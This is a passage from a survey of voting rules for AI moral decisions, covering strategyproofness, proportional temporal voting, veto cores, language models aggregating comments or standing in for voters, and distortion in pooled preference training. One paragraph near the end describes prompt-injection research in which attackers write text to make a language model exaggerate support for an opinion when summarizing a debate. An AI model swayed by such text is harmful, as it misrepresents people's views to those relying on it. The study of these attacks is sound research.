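When each dilemma has two alternatives, voting on each one separately gives voters no reason to lie. *Algorithmic Impact* proves this for preferences that are weighted sums, under any rule in which an extra vote for one side never hurts that side. Voters can't gain by exaggerating because a ballot records only which side they choose. But under simple majority rule, a uniform minority of 30% still loses every dispute, so removing the reason to lie doesn't give it more influence.

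The proof also assumes that each voter's true weights are known. If a system has to learn the weights from 13 answers, a voter whose honest answers would produce a misleading model might still get a better outcome by changing a few of them.

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) proves that with four or more alternatives and nine or more voters (except for a few specific numbers of voters), no strategyproof rule for producing a collective ranking can always follow the majority order when there is one. It also cites a long-known result that no strategyproof method for choosing a single winner can always pick the alternative that beats all others head to head. Copeland's rule always picks that alternative, so voters can sometimes gain by lying.

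Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the same conflict in systems that learn weights from comparisons. In one example, one person values only the first of two features and another values only the second. Option a offers 0.5 of each feature, and option b offers 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both answer honestly, option a wins with a total benefit of 1, against 0.75 for option b. If the first person pretends to dislike the second feature, the two people's weights for it cancel and option b wins. This raises the first person's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 but lowers the total benefit. The majority in Feffer and colleagues' game misreports its preferences in the same way.

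Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method for k people will in some cases achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. Their proof rests on a theorem of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, by which a strategyproof voting rule either always follows one fixed voter's preference or chooses between two fixed alternatives. Both kinds of rule can produce very bad results, because everyone else may want the opposite of what the fixed voter wants, and the two fixed alternatives may be worth almost nothing to anyone. For 1.3 million voters, the worst-case guarantee is therefore at most one part in 1.3 million, which is negligible.

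They therefore settle for a method that limits the gain from lying. It fits each person's weights, allows for the uncertainty in them, and takes the coordinate-wise median. It then picks the policy that does best under the least favorable weights consistent with the data. To avoid the problem of direction described above, they assume the system can vary the average amount of each feature independently of the others. A car choosing between two or three ways to crash cannot do this in any one dilemma, though it may have more freedom across many dilemmas.

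The possible gain from lying scales with √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers from each person. For 23 features and 14 answers, that term is about 1.3, and reducing it to 0.13 would take 1,400 answers per person. The bound on how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one contains the same term multiplied by the number of people. The method is therefore better suited to a small panel whose members each answer many questions than to a public website where most people answer 13.

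*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead ties the limit to a group's size. It considers rules that choose among alternatives partly at random. It requires that a group with a share w of the population can't, by misreporting, raise the chance of its favorite alternative above γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. If γ₁ is 1, a 30% group can't raise that chance above 30% by lying. If γ₁ is ½, the ceiling is 65%. The limit also applies to majorities, so with γ₁ at 1, a 70% group can't raise its favorite's chance above 70% by lying, whereas under averaging it can win every dispute.

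## Sharing decisions over time and setting limits by consent

A random draw gives minorities their share of decisions only by chance. A system that records past decisions can give them that share without a lottery, by favoring voters who have rarely had their way. Chandak and colleagues study voting rules of this kind, which aim for a fair sequence of decisions instead of the best answer to each one.

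### What a group deserves

In their model, the same n voters decide T questions, one per round. Each round has its own alternatives, and each voter approves one or more of them. A voter's satisfaction is the number of rounds won by an alternative they approved. Under approval voting, which picks the alternative with the most approvals, a fixed bloc of 51% wins every round.

A group agrees in a round if all its members approve some common alternative. If a group with a share α of the voters agrees in a share β of the T rounds, it is guaranteed to get its way in at least αβT rounds, rounded down. In ten rounds, a group with 30% of the voters is guaranteed three decisions if it agrees every time, and two if it agrees in only seven rounds, because 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. The designer doesn't have to identify the groups, since the guarantee covers every possible set of voters.

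"Gets its way" can mean two things. Under proportional justified representation, at least one member of the group must approve the decision in each of those rounds, but it can be a different member each time, so every member may approve fewer decisions than the group deserves. Suppose two of four voters both approve a in all eight rounds, while one also approves b and the other c. Together they deserve four decisions. Two wins for b and two for c satisfy this guarantee, yet each voter approves only two decisions. Extended justified representation is stricter, requiring at least one member to approve four decisions.

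*The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) credits Bulteau and colleagues with the first study of such guarantees over time, which adapted them from committee elections. The guarantees can't be strengthened much. Chandak and colleagues prove that if slightly smaller groups were also entitled to a share, then in some cases no sequence of decisions could satisfy every entitled group.

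### Ten decisions with a 70/30 split

Sequential Phragmén adapts a method that Phragmén proposed in 1894 for electing the Swedish parliament. Each decision carries a fixed load, say 100 points, which the rule divides among voters who approve the winner. In each round, it picks the alternative whose supporters would end up with the lowest load. If k supporters each carry x points, a win raises their loads to x + 100/k. (When supporters have unequal loads, the rule assigns the new points to those who carry the least.)

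Suppose 70 of 100 voters always approve one alternative and the other 30 always approve another.

| Round | Load of each majority voter if the majority wins | Load of each minority voter if the minority wins | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 3.3 | Majority |
| 2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Majority |
| 3 | 4.3 | 3.3 | Minority |
| 4 | 4.3 | 6.7 | Majority |
| 5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | Majority |
| 6 | 7.1 | 6.7 | Minority |
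| 7 | 7.1 | 10 | Majority |
| 8 | 8.6 | 10 | Majority |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | Majority, after a tie |
| 10 | 11.4 | 10 | Minority |

The minority wins three rounds, and the proof shows why it can't win fewer. Until its third win, its members carry at most 200 points in total, so another win would leave each with at most 300/30 = 10 points. Before then, the rule never picks an alternative that would leave its supporters with more than that. The 70 majority voters can therefore take on at most 700 points in rounds that the minority loses, enough for only seven decisions.

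Chandak and colleagues also study two other rules. In the Method of Equal Shares, voters start with equal budgets and pay for the decisions they approve. Here each voter has 1 unit and each decision costs 10. The rule picks the alternative that costs its supporters the least per person, so the majority wins the first seven rounds, which uses up its budget, and the minority wins the last three. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) chooses the whole sequence at once. It counts a voter's first win as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on, and maximizes the total. PAV also gives the majority seven wins and the minority three, because an eighth win for the majority would add 70/8 = 8.75 but take away the minority's third, which is worth 30/3 = 10.

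The rules differ if the minority agrees only in the first seven rounds and each of its members wants something different in the last three.

| Rule | Information it needs in advance | Minority wins if it agrees in all ten rounds | Minority wins if it agrees only in the first seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sequential Phragmén | None | 3 | 2 |
| Equal Shares | Number of rounds | 3 | 0 |
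| PAV | All the votes in all the rounds | 3 | 3 |

Under Equal Shares, the minority still has all its money after round seven, but no member can pay for a decision alone. The usual ways of finishing the sequence then give the remaining rounds to the majority. Sequential Phragmén always meets the weaker guarantee, and PAV always meets the stricter one. Equal Shares meets the stricter one only for groups that agree in every round.

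Of the three proportional rules, a fleet of cars could use only Sequential Phragmén, because nobody knows in advance which dilemmas the cars will meet, or how many. However, voters can exploit this rule by leaving a popular alternative off their ballots when they expect it to win anyway. They then avoid a share of the load and have more influence later. Chandak and colleagues note that no proportional rule in this setting can be strategyproof.

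Their model uses approvals, whereas a random utility model gives a full ranking. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) studies the ranked case. *Full Justified Representation in Temporal Voting* (2026) studies another open problem they listed, a stronger guarantee called full justified representation.

### Countries as voters

Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data. They fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each of the 197 countries with more than 100 answers, because models of individuals based on 13 answers are unreliable, and gave each country's model one vote. For comparison, they trained one model on the pooled answers, 100 from each country, and selected the alternative it scored highest.

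The test had 100 rounds with 100 alternatives each, and each country approved only its favorite. The countries mostly agreed on randomly drawn alternatives, so the researchers drew each round's alternatives from the 500, out of 240,000, that the countries ranked most differently.

The pooled model and approval voting made the same choice in 84% of rounds and scored almost the same on every measure. Five proportional rules, including the three above, agreed with the pooled model less often. They spread satisfaction much more evenly among the countries, and the country at the 25th percentile of satisfaction was happy with more decisions. So the pooled model behaved like a plurality vote rather than a proportional rule, even though it was trained on equal numbers of answers from each country.

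The proportional rules can't beat approval voting on average satisfaction, because approval voting maximizes it by definition, but the loss may be small. On ballots from U.S. elections in California and Colorado, PAV made satisfaction more equal while lowering the average by an almost negligible amount.

The experiment shows what happens when countries disagree, but it was designed to make them disagree, and a car rarely has 100 options. The guarantee is also weak for small groups of voters. With 197 voters and 100 rounds, a single country with unusual values is not guaranteed any decisions, while two countries that share a favorite in every round are guaranteed one. Chandak and colleagues call the experiment small and say it does not show that such models are fit for use.

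### Delegates for absent voters

Voting rules that take past rounds into account assume that everyone votes in every round. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating absent voters as approving nothing distorts the record of past rounds. Under Sequential Phragmén, absent voters take on no load even when they like the result, so they return with too much influence.

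Shah and colleagues propose giving each person a delegate, a learned model that votes for them only when they are absent. The delegate uses the person's past approvals to estimate how much they value each feature and how high an alternative must score to win their approval. The person's later votes improve the delegate.

In their simulations, a majority of 14 voters and a minority of six chose among five alternatives in each of 50 rounds. The researchers measured the longest run of rounds in which a voter approved none of the decisions, and how unequal the voters' influence was.

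Absences generally made both measures worse, especially under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, which give more weight to voters who have had less than their fair share. Under Sequential Phragmén, the longest losing runs grew, but influence became slightly more equal. Even approval voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority was absent.

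With delegates, the results typically did not differ significantly from those with full turnout. They stayed fairly stable until voters missed more than half the rounds, after which the delegates had too little to learn from. However, under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, slightly fewer voters received a share in line with their support than with full turnout.

These conditions suit the delegates. The simulated voters and the delegates both use weighted sums, and the voters' preferences never change. A voter who attends half the rounds gives 125 yes-or-no answers about alternatives with only five features, far more per feature than a typical Moral Machine visitor. Majority and minority voters are equally likely to be absent. If illness or working hours kept minority voters away more often, their delegates would be needed more but would have less data.

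### Taking turns when the victims differ

Chandak and colleagues suggest uses such as hiring in a university department, where members who lose one vote can expect to win another. Food donations are similar, since an organization that misses one delivery can receive the next. In a series of car crashes, however, only the voters take turns. If the same dilemma came up in rounds 2 and 3 of the example above, the car would kill different people each time, and those who died in round 3 would gain nothing from the majority's next win.

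The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a state should act on "a single, coherent set of principles" even when its citizens disagree about justice. He called this ideal integrity, and *The Rise and Decline of Integrity* (Waldron, 2019) connects it with the older ideal of treating like cases alike. Dworkin objected to laws that settle a moral disagreement by treating similar accidents differently on arbitrary grounds. A car does much the same if it follows the majority's principles in one crash and the minority's in the next.

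Waldron sympathizes with the ideal but finds gaps in Dworkin's argument for it. In particular, he thinks Dworkin never explained why treating people as equals requires consistency with past decisions that now seem mistaken.

The case against taking turns doesn't depend on Dworkin's theory. A victim's family could reasonably expect an explanation that refers to the crash, such as how many lives were at stake. Under a rule that takes turns, the explanation would be that other voters had won too often in earlier crashes involving other people.

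Taking turns does spread the risk, while a fixed rule puts the same kinds of people at risk every time. People who don't know whether they will be the passenger or the pedestrian might prefer taking turns for that reason. But a lottery would also spread the risk, and it would give two people in identical situations the same chance.

The basic model also counts every round equally, so a group could use up its share on a choice between two minor injuries and then lose a round that involves five deaths. Chandak and colleagues mention weighting rounds by importance as an extension.

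### Proportional shares from one fixed rule

Baharav and colleagues show that a single weight vector can give each group its share without taking turns. The 2018 average shortchanges minorities, and they replace it with what they call the angular mean. This is the vector θ that minimizes

α₁ × angle(θ, θ₁)² + α₂ × angle(θ, θ₂)² + …,

where θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the groups' vectors and α₁, α₂ and so on are their shares of the voters. For two groups, the minimum lies at a point between their vectors that divides the angle in proportion to their sizes. With a 30% minority at 150 degrees from the majority, θ is 45 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority then wins 45/150 = 30% of the disputes, compared with 13% under the plain average. Two identical dilemmas always get the same answer.

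Baharav and colleagues prove that, if differences between alternatives are equally likely to point in every direction, each group agrees with at least its proportional share of the pairwise comparisons in the long run, however many groups there are. Comparisons on which everyone agrees also count, so the guarantee matters only when groups disagree strongly. No fixed weight vector can guarantee proportional shares within every set of alternatives. The shortfall shrinks quickly as the sets grow, but a car usually has only a few options.

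Voters in the Moral Machine, kidney allocation and food donation data were similar enough that every rule tested easily met the long-run standard. When the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, the angular mean was substantially more proportional than the plain average and the geometric median, and often more than Borda. A version of Borda that tracks past rounds was more proportional still, which shows that using one fixed rule sacrifices some proportionality.

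When two groups are exactly opposed and the minority is 30%, the angular mean must point 54 degrees away from the majority's vector, in an arbitrary direction. It therefore gives weight to features that neither group cares about, and those features determine which group wins each dispute. The angular mean also doesn't stop a strategic majority. If the groups are 90 degrees apart and the minority is honest, the majority can report a vector about 39 degrees from its own, on the side away from the minority, and the angular mean will match the majority's true vector exactly.

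### What society will permit

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* is instead about which alternatives society will permit. Each voter assigns a value to every alternative and approves those above a personal threshold. The result is a set of permitted alternatives, which may contain all of them or none. Someone else then chooses from this set, so each alternative in it has to be defensible on its own.

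The paper gives three reasons to exclude an alternative: too few people approve it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better one exists. An approval threshold, such as half the voters, takes care of the first. For the second, the paper adapts a voting procedure by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group S of voters who all disapprove of alternative c can block it if

share of alternatives that everyone in S prefers to c > 1 − |S|/n.

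A 30% minority can block an alternative if all its members disapprove of it and agree that more than 70% of the alternatives are better. The alternatives that no group can block form the disapproval veto core.

The paper's first theorem concerns rules that can name the group responsible for each exclusion. It assumes four conditions:

- If voters split into two camps with opposite rankings, and one camp disapproves of everything, that camp can block a share of the alternatives equal to its share of the voters, starting with those it likes least.
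- Whether a group can block an alternative depends only on its own members' views.
- A group that can block c can still do so after a member comes to prefer additional alternatives to c.
- It can also still do so after a member approves more alternatives, as long as c is not among them.

Any rule that meets these conditions excludes everything that the disapproval veto core excludes. The proof starts with two opposed camps, where the first condition lets the minority block c. It then changes the voters' views step by step into the actual ones, and the other conditions ensure that that group can still block c after each step.

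The veto core can permit an alternative c that almost nobody approves, if those who object to it agree on little else. The approval-weighted veto core corrects this by replacing |S|/n with |S| divided by the number of voters who approve c. If 30% of voters object to c and the rest approve it, the ratio is 30/70, so the objectors need only agree that 57% of the alternatives are better. If more than half the voters disapprove of c, the ratio is above one and they can always block it.

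In general, s voters out of n can block a share s/(n − s) of the alternatives, however the others vote. That is about 11% for a tenth of the voters and 82% for a group of 45%. Both figures exceed the group's share of the voters, s/n, and Moulin proved that any rule giving every group more than s/n will sometimes exclude every alternative. For example, if one half of the voters rejects half of the alternatives and the other half rejects the rest, nothing remains. A legislature can then keep the current law, but a car with failed brakes must still take some action.

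To deal with the third reason, the paper compares the remaining alternatives by a majority vote that takes disapproval into account. If any alternatives have everyone's approval, only those remain. The combined rule satisfies all three principles.

### Consent among 137 countries

For its Moral Machine test, the paper uses models of 137 countries as voters. The alternatives are 100 policies, each a list of 24 weights drawn at random. In half of the 60 simulated elections, each country approves a fixed share of the policies, ranging from its top 20% to its top 40%. In the other half, each country approves the policies that match its view on more than half of the dilemmas where it has a strong preference.

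| Rule | Approval of the least popular permitted policy (median) | Permitted policies that at least one country rejected (average per election) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by half the voters | 52% | 27 |
| Disapproval veto core | 28% | 34 |
| Approval-weighted veto core | 61% | 26 |
| Approval-weighted veto core, then majority comparisons | 100% | 0 |

In all 60 elections, the disapproval veto core allowed policies that lacked majority support, so protecting minorities is not enough to ensure broad support. The combined rule allowed only policies that all 137 countries approved, and every election had at least one such policy.

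The unanimity is due more to the voters than to the rule. In the 60 elections with country models as voters, the simple majority threshold never permitted a policy that a minority could have blocked under the veto core. In 60 elections based on kidney-allocation preferences, where the voters were 301 individuals, this happened 37 times. Because country models leave out disagreement within each country, all 137 models can approve a policy even if a large minority in every country objects to it.

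## Written judgments and language models as voters

Most of the systems described so far represent each case as a list of features their designers chose. People who explain a judgment in their own words can mention anything they think matters, such as a promise or a provocation. But their words must then be translated into a form that a voting rule can count, and mistakes in the translation affect every later step.

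### Life jackets and stated priorities

Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, collected both choices and explanations. They asked 673 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to imagine a plane about to crash with one life jacket on board, and to rank the passengers by who should get it. The passengers still had a fixed list of seven features: age, sex, health, income, number of dependents, the chance of surviving without the jacket, and how much the jacket would raise that chance. Each voter ranked two to four passengers in each of 17 scenarios, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons, about twice as many as a typical Moral Machine visitor makes.

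The researchers tested a lexicographic model, which ranks the features by importance. It compares two passengers on the most important feature and uses the next one only if they tie. "Women and children first" is a rule of this kind.

| Model fitted to each voter | Accuracy on answers used for fitting | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 78% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 79% | 64% |
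| Decision tree | 82% | 64% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 84% | 65% |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 90% | 64% |

The lexicographic model predicts new answers almost as well as the neural networks and is much easier to explain, but none of the models predicts them well.

Mohsin and colleagues then had the models vote in 29 scenarios that groups of voters had in common. The models' votes produced the same winner as the voters' real rankings in 34% to 62% of scenarios, depending on the model and the voting rule. Guessing would succeed about a third of the time. With the Borda count, the neural networks were right in 62% of scenarios and logistic regression in 38%. With plurality, these two figures were reversed. This pattern is hard to interpret with only 29 scenarios. All the models predicted the right winner in the one scenario that all 673 voters had ranked, as expected if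 errors cancel in large groups, but this is a single case.

The voters also rated each feature's importance from 0 to 10. On average, they rated sex and income low, yet the orders that best fit many voters' choices put these two features ahead of the chances of survival. An order based on a voter's own ratings matched 65% of that voter's choices, while the best-fitting order matched 80%. The researchers conclude that learning from dilemmas is better than asking about priorities. But they measured the 80% on the same answers they used to find the order, and the learned orders matched only 62% of new answers. People's stated priorities may therefore be about as good a guide as a model learned from two dozen answers.

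### Learning preferences from comments

The life-jacket voters also wrote short explanations of their choices, but the models did not use them. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Making Group Decisions from Natural Language-Based Preferences* (Mohsin, Luo and colleagues), does use text. It draws on 53 discussions from an online forum where people compared two or three colleges. Software scored how positive each comment was about each college, a learned model turned the scores into preferences, and a voting rule picked a college.

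The first step was the weak point. One parent wrote that a daughter had chosen Harvard over Yale but was happy with both offers, and the software gave both colleges a score of zero despite the clear preference. The learned models identified the preference in 56% to 60% of comments, compared with 56% for simply choosing the college with the higher score. In the 13 discussions of three colleges, the predicted group decision was right seven or eight times. A current language model would have little trouble with the parent's comment, so these results reflect the limits of the software of the time more than those of the approach.

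The project's work on voting has held up better. Mohsin and colleagues divide each voter's vote among the possible rankings according to their probabilities in that voter's model, which is equivalent to voting on the mean profile. They prove that if the margin is large enough, the winner is very likely to be the same as in a vote where each voter's ranking is drawn at random from that voter's model. For example, with 1,000 voters and four alternatives, the two methods agree with a probability of at least 99.8% if at least 150 voters would have to change their rankings to produce a different winner. In tests with models of 1,000 Moral Machine respondents, the two methods nearly always agreed even when the margin was small.

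### Comments as weighted claims

*Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) applies a language model to a harder kind of text, from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Commenters can blame the poster, the other side, everyone or nobody. After 18 hours, the forum adopts the verdict of the comment with the most upvotes.

The researchers' system uses GPT-5.1 to turn each comment into yes-or-no answers to four questions about the poster: did they cause harm, did they intend it, did they show empathy, and did they apologize? GPT-5.1 also rates the quality of each comment from 1 to 5 in five respects, which determine its weight:

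weight on harm and intent = (justification + deliberation) × freedom from bias

weight on empathy and apology = (ethical principle + fairness) × freedom from bias

The weights range from 2 to 50, so one comment can count as much as 25 others. The program Z3 then looks for the set of four answers that contradicts the smallest total weight of comments. Fixed rules turn these answers into a verdict. The poster is not to blame if there was no unjustified harm, and is to blame if the harm was intentional. If the harm was accidental, nobody is to blame when the poster showed empathy or apologized, and otherwise everyone is to blame.

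Munir and colleagues describe this as a search for the most consistent account of the conflict. However, they impose no logical rules connecting the four answers, so the best answer to each question is the one with more weight. The system therefore takes four separate weighted majority votes, which a program could count without Z3.

Separate votes can produce a verdict that few of the commenters' own claims support. Suppose three comments have equal weight.

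| Comment | Harm? | Intended? | Apology or empathy? | Verdict under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | Poster to blame |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | Nobody to blame |
| Third | No | Yes | No | Poster not to blame |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No | Poster to blame |

The system blames the poster even though only the first comment's claims lead to that verdict, because one majority supports the claim of harm and a different majority supports the claim of intent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The system could detect the problem from the commenters' verdicts, but it doesn't use them.

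The system overturned the forum's verdict on 372 (62%) of 600 posts chosen because opinion was divided. Most often, it blamed a poster whom the forum had cleared. One of these posters had called someone at the door a creep and slammed the door. Many commenters excused this because the poster's sister had been intrusive, but several highly rated comments pointed out that the person at the door was described as autistic.

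Munir and colleagues say the verdicts are stricter because careful commenters notice what posters leave out, and because upvotes encourage people to follow the crowd. Voting separately on harm and intent may also contribute, as in the example above. The 62% is hard to interpret because the forum's verdict comes from a single popular comment and may not be the majority's view. A simple count of all the commenters' verdicts might have overturned many of the same decisions. Without that count for comparison, the figure doesn't show how much the weights or the four questions matter.

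### What the human evaluators' agreement shows

Three reviewers also judged 50 of the posts without seeing the forum's verdict or the system's four answers. The system's verdicts agreed with theirs on 43 posts (86%). With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be between 74% and 93%.

If the system also overturned 62% of the forum's verdicts on these posts, it disagreed with the forum on 31 of them. The reviewers disagreed with the system on only seven posts, so they would have sided with it against the forum on at least 24, or about half the posts. The 86% agreement is therefore evidence that the system judges conflicts much as these three people do. Munir and colleagues call it a consistency check and accept that the reviewers bring their own moral views.

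The reviewers' approval is not evidence that the system represents the commenters, which is the usual purpose of combining their judgments. If the reviewers' opinion is the standard, a designer could ask reviewers and ignore the comments. A better test of the aggregation would measure how many commenters in each discussion accept the system's verdict, and whether those who reject it change their minds when they see the four answers.

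People checked 400 comments and found that GPT-5.1 had translated 81% of them acceptably. In 7%, it attributed something to the wrong person, which is a serious mistake when the question is who was at fault. Because the same language model reads every comment, it may misread many of them in the same way, and adding more comments would not correct that.

### Looking for a middle ground

George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for statements that don't directly contradict anything anyone has said, whereas a weighted vote overrules the people who lose it. They build on a definition that Ozaki and others had earlier worked out for if-then rules.

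Their main example is an invented disagreement about the Moral Machine. One participant would rather save one adult and four children than two adults, three children and three dogs. Another prefers the second group. A possible middle ground is that the first group is at least as worth saving as the second group without its dogs. The first participant has to accept this, because losing the dogs can't make the second group more worth saving. The other can accept it too, if the dogs were the reason for preferring the second group.

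George and Ozaki define a middle ground as a set of statements that meets five conditions:

- Someone could consistently accept all of it, and someone could reject it.
- If the participants don't contradict one another, it is equivalent to everything they said.
- Each of its statements is compatible with every individual statement that any participant made.
- Each of its statements follows from what at least one participant said.
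- No stronger set of statements meets the other conditions.

The third condition offers less protection than it seems. If the second participant chose the group with more adults and doesn't care about dogs, they will reject the proposed middle ground, even though it fits the one preference they stated.

A middle ground can also take one side completely. Suppose Eva would save a doctor before an athlete and a dog before a cat, and Finn has the opposite preferences. If the choice is between a doctor with a dog and an athlete with a cat, Eva's preferences imply saving the doctor and the dog. This conclusion is compatible with each of Finn's preferences alone, since someone who favors athletes might care even more about dogs, and someone who favors cats might care even more about doctors. It contradicts only the two preferences together, so it can be part of a middle ground. By the same reasoning,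 so can Finn's conclusion, but no middle ground can contain both. George and Ozaki use an abstract case with this structure to prove that middle grounds are not always unique. They also prove that sometimes none exists.

If everyone compares alternatives lexicographically, a computer can quickly determine whether a middle ground exists by checking two statements for each feature, or 40 for the Moral Machine's 20 types of character. If people may also add features together, for example by counting adults and children as humans, even checking whether a set of statements is consistent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

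The number of people who hold a view makes no difference here, because a single objection can exclude a statement. With 1.3 million voters, very few statements would probably remain. George and Ozaki acknowledge that a middle ground may not be enough to reach a decision. A middle ground could help a hospital committee find out where its members agree, but a car would still need another way to choose.

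### Language models in place of voters

A language model can also stand in for a voter. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using government policies rather than moral dilemmas. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 visitors to a website chose between pairs of proposals, such as curbing tax evasion or privatizing more state-owned companies. The 67 proposals came from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The visitors made 8,719 choices, about 33 each.

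The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants. They described each participant by characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kind of description. Llama 2 was right 76.7% of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, and Mistral and Falcon about 69%.

Gudiño and colleagues compared the language models with a rule that assumes people always choose proposals from the candidate on their side of politics. They split the choices by the participant's politics and the candidate's program, and the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The models also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule cannot predict.

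The models of Brazilian voters describe demographic groups, much as the Moral Machine country models describe nations, so these figures don't show that a language model can learn one person's values. Two left-wing 26-year-old men with master's degrees who live in Rio de Janeiro get the same predictions, however much they disagree. In the kidney cases, language models also gave far more uniform answers than people did.

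The language models' predictions of the group's overall preferences may not depend much on demographics, since they stayed about equally good when Gudiño and colleagues changed which characteristics they included. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from learning which proposals are popular with almost everyone. Comparing the models with a rule that always picks the proposal that did better in the training data would help test this, but the researchers compare them only with the rule based on political sides.

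Knowing what is popular may be enough to estimate collective preferences. The researchers gave each proposal a Borda-style score, the share of its comparisons that it won. Scores from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the full group's scores. Adding a language model's predictions for a fifth of the other participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo helped even more when it also had some of each person's own answers, which is closer to how virtual democracy works.

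All six language models predicted left-leaning and college-educated participants more accurately than others, even when the researchers balanced the training data. A vote among such models would misrepresent conservatives and people without degrees more often. The order of the proposals also affected the models' answers, and in some cases a model gave the same answer to both orders less than 70% of the time.

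The first chapter of a 2026 dissertation, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), repeats the study's data, models and accuracy figures, so it is not a new test. Language models are now much better than the ones used in the study, so the accuracy could probably be higher today. But even a perfect model can't tell from someone's age and politics how they differ from other people with the same description.

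In the dissertation's third chapter, Gudiño-Rosero studies prompt injection, a risk that comes with written input. An attacker writes text designed to change how a language model behaves, for example to make it exaggerate support for one opinion when it summarizes a debate. Gudiño-Rosero studies how well such attacks work under different balances of opinion and with different rhetorical strategies. A system that weights Reddit comments by their quality has a similar weakness, because commenters who learn what GPT-5.1 rates highly can write in that style.

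### One model trained on everyone's comparisons

Developers of language models usually fit one model to the pooled comparisons of many people. As with the kidney patients, a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the alternatives in Borda order if all pairs are compared equally often. This is because, at the best fit, each alternative's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and a higher score means more predicted wins.

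That raises the question of how good the Borda winner is for the people who supplied the comparisons. Kahng and colleagues' result, that prediction errors rarely change a clear Borda order, doesn't answer it. Gölz and colleagues use a measure called distortion:

distortion = highest average benefit of any alternative / average benefit of the chosen one,

taken for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is ever lost, and a distortion of 2 means that up to half of the possible benefit can be lost.

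As before, each person's benefit u from an alternative lies between 0 and 1. The person prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number s measures how closely choices follow benefits. If s is 5, people choose an alternative worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99.3% of cases.

Suppose that s is 5 and that 100 people compare two alternatives, a and b. For 19 of them, a is worth 1 and b is worth nothing. For the other 81, b is worth 0.1 and a is worth nothing. The first group chooses a 99.3% of the time. The second group has little at stake and chooses b only 62.2% of the time. The expected share of choices for a is

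0.19 × 0.993 + 0.81 × 0.378 = 0.495,

so b tends to win by a tiny margin. The average benefit of b is 0.081, while that of a is 0.19, so the ratio is about 2.3 and more than half of the possible benefit is lost.

If each person answers only once, the pooled data can't show this, because a population in which everyone very slightly prefers b would produce the same near-even split. In that population, b would be the right choice.

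Gölz and colleagues prove that with one answer per person and many alternatives, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)).

A voting rule called maximal lotteries has a distortion of exactly K. It picks an alternative at random, with probabilities chosen so that people prefer the pick to any given rival at least half the time on average. Borda's distortion is at most K² and can be about as high as s when s is large. Alipour and Goyal later lowered Borda's upper limit to 2K and proved the same limit for Copeland's rule.

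| Method | Guaranteed share of the best average benefit, s = 5 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one answer per person | 39% | 20% |
| Maximal lotteries | 39% | 20% |
| Borda, 2025 bound | 16% | 4% |
| Borda and Copeland, 2026 bound | 20% | 10% |

The 2026 bound is an improvement only when s is above about 3.8, meaning people choose the best possible alternative over the worst more than about 98% of the time. For lower values of s, K² is smaller than 2K.

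The guarantees get worse as people's choices become more reliable. Someone who chooses option *a* 99% of the time may gain twice as much from it as someone who chooses it 90% of the time, but their answers look almost the same. But these guarantees cover the worst case, and the loss may be small where people have similar amounts at stake.

Developers also limit how far training can move a language model from its original behavior, which can make pooled fitting much worse. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, almost all the comparisons involve a popular answer c, which the original model hardly ever gives. A tiny minority loves answer b, so b beats c slightly more often than a does, and the pooled fit scores b above a. The limit on training prevents the model from switching to c, so it gives b, although a is far better for the average person. The loss in such cases can grow exponentially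 with s. Maximal lotteries keep the guarantee of K under the same limit but have the drawbacks of any lottery.

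## Whether a crowd's vote can justify a decision

A voting rule that guarantees a share of the achievable benefit may still give people no reason to accept a decision just because others would have made it. Supporters of these systems offer three such reasons. The crowd's combined view may be the best substitute for moral principles that nobody agrees on. It may be more accurate than one person's view. Or people may have a right to a say in rules that bind them, whether or not they judge well.

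### Agreement in place of truth

Noothigattu and colleagues rely mainly on the first reason. They adopt the idea, from earlier work on fairness in machine learning, that designers who lack the true moral principles must use an "approximation as agreed upon by society". Their system produces this approximation by combining opinions, though only as a last resort.

The argument is strongest where nearly everyone agrees, for example that a car should kill one person rather than five, but a designer hardly needs a vote to learn that. Where people are split, combining their views does not create agreement.

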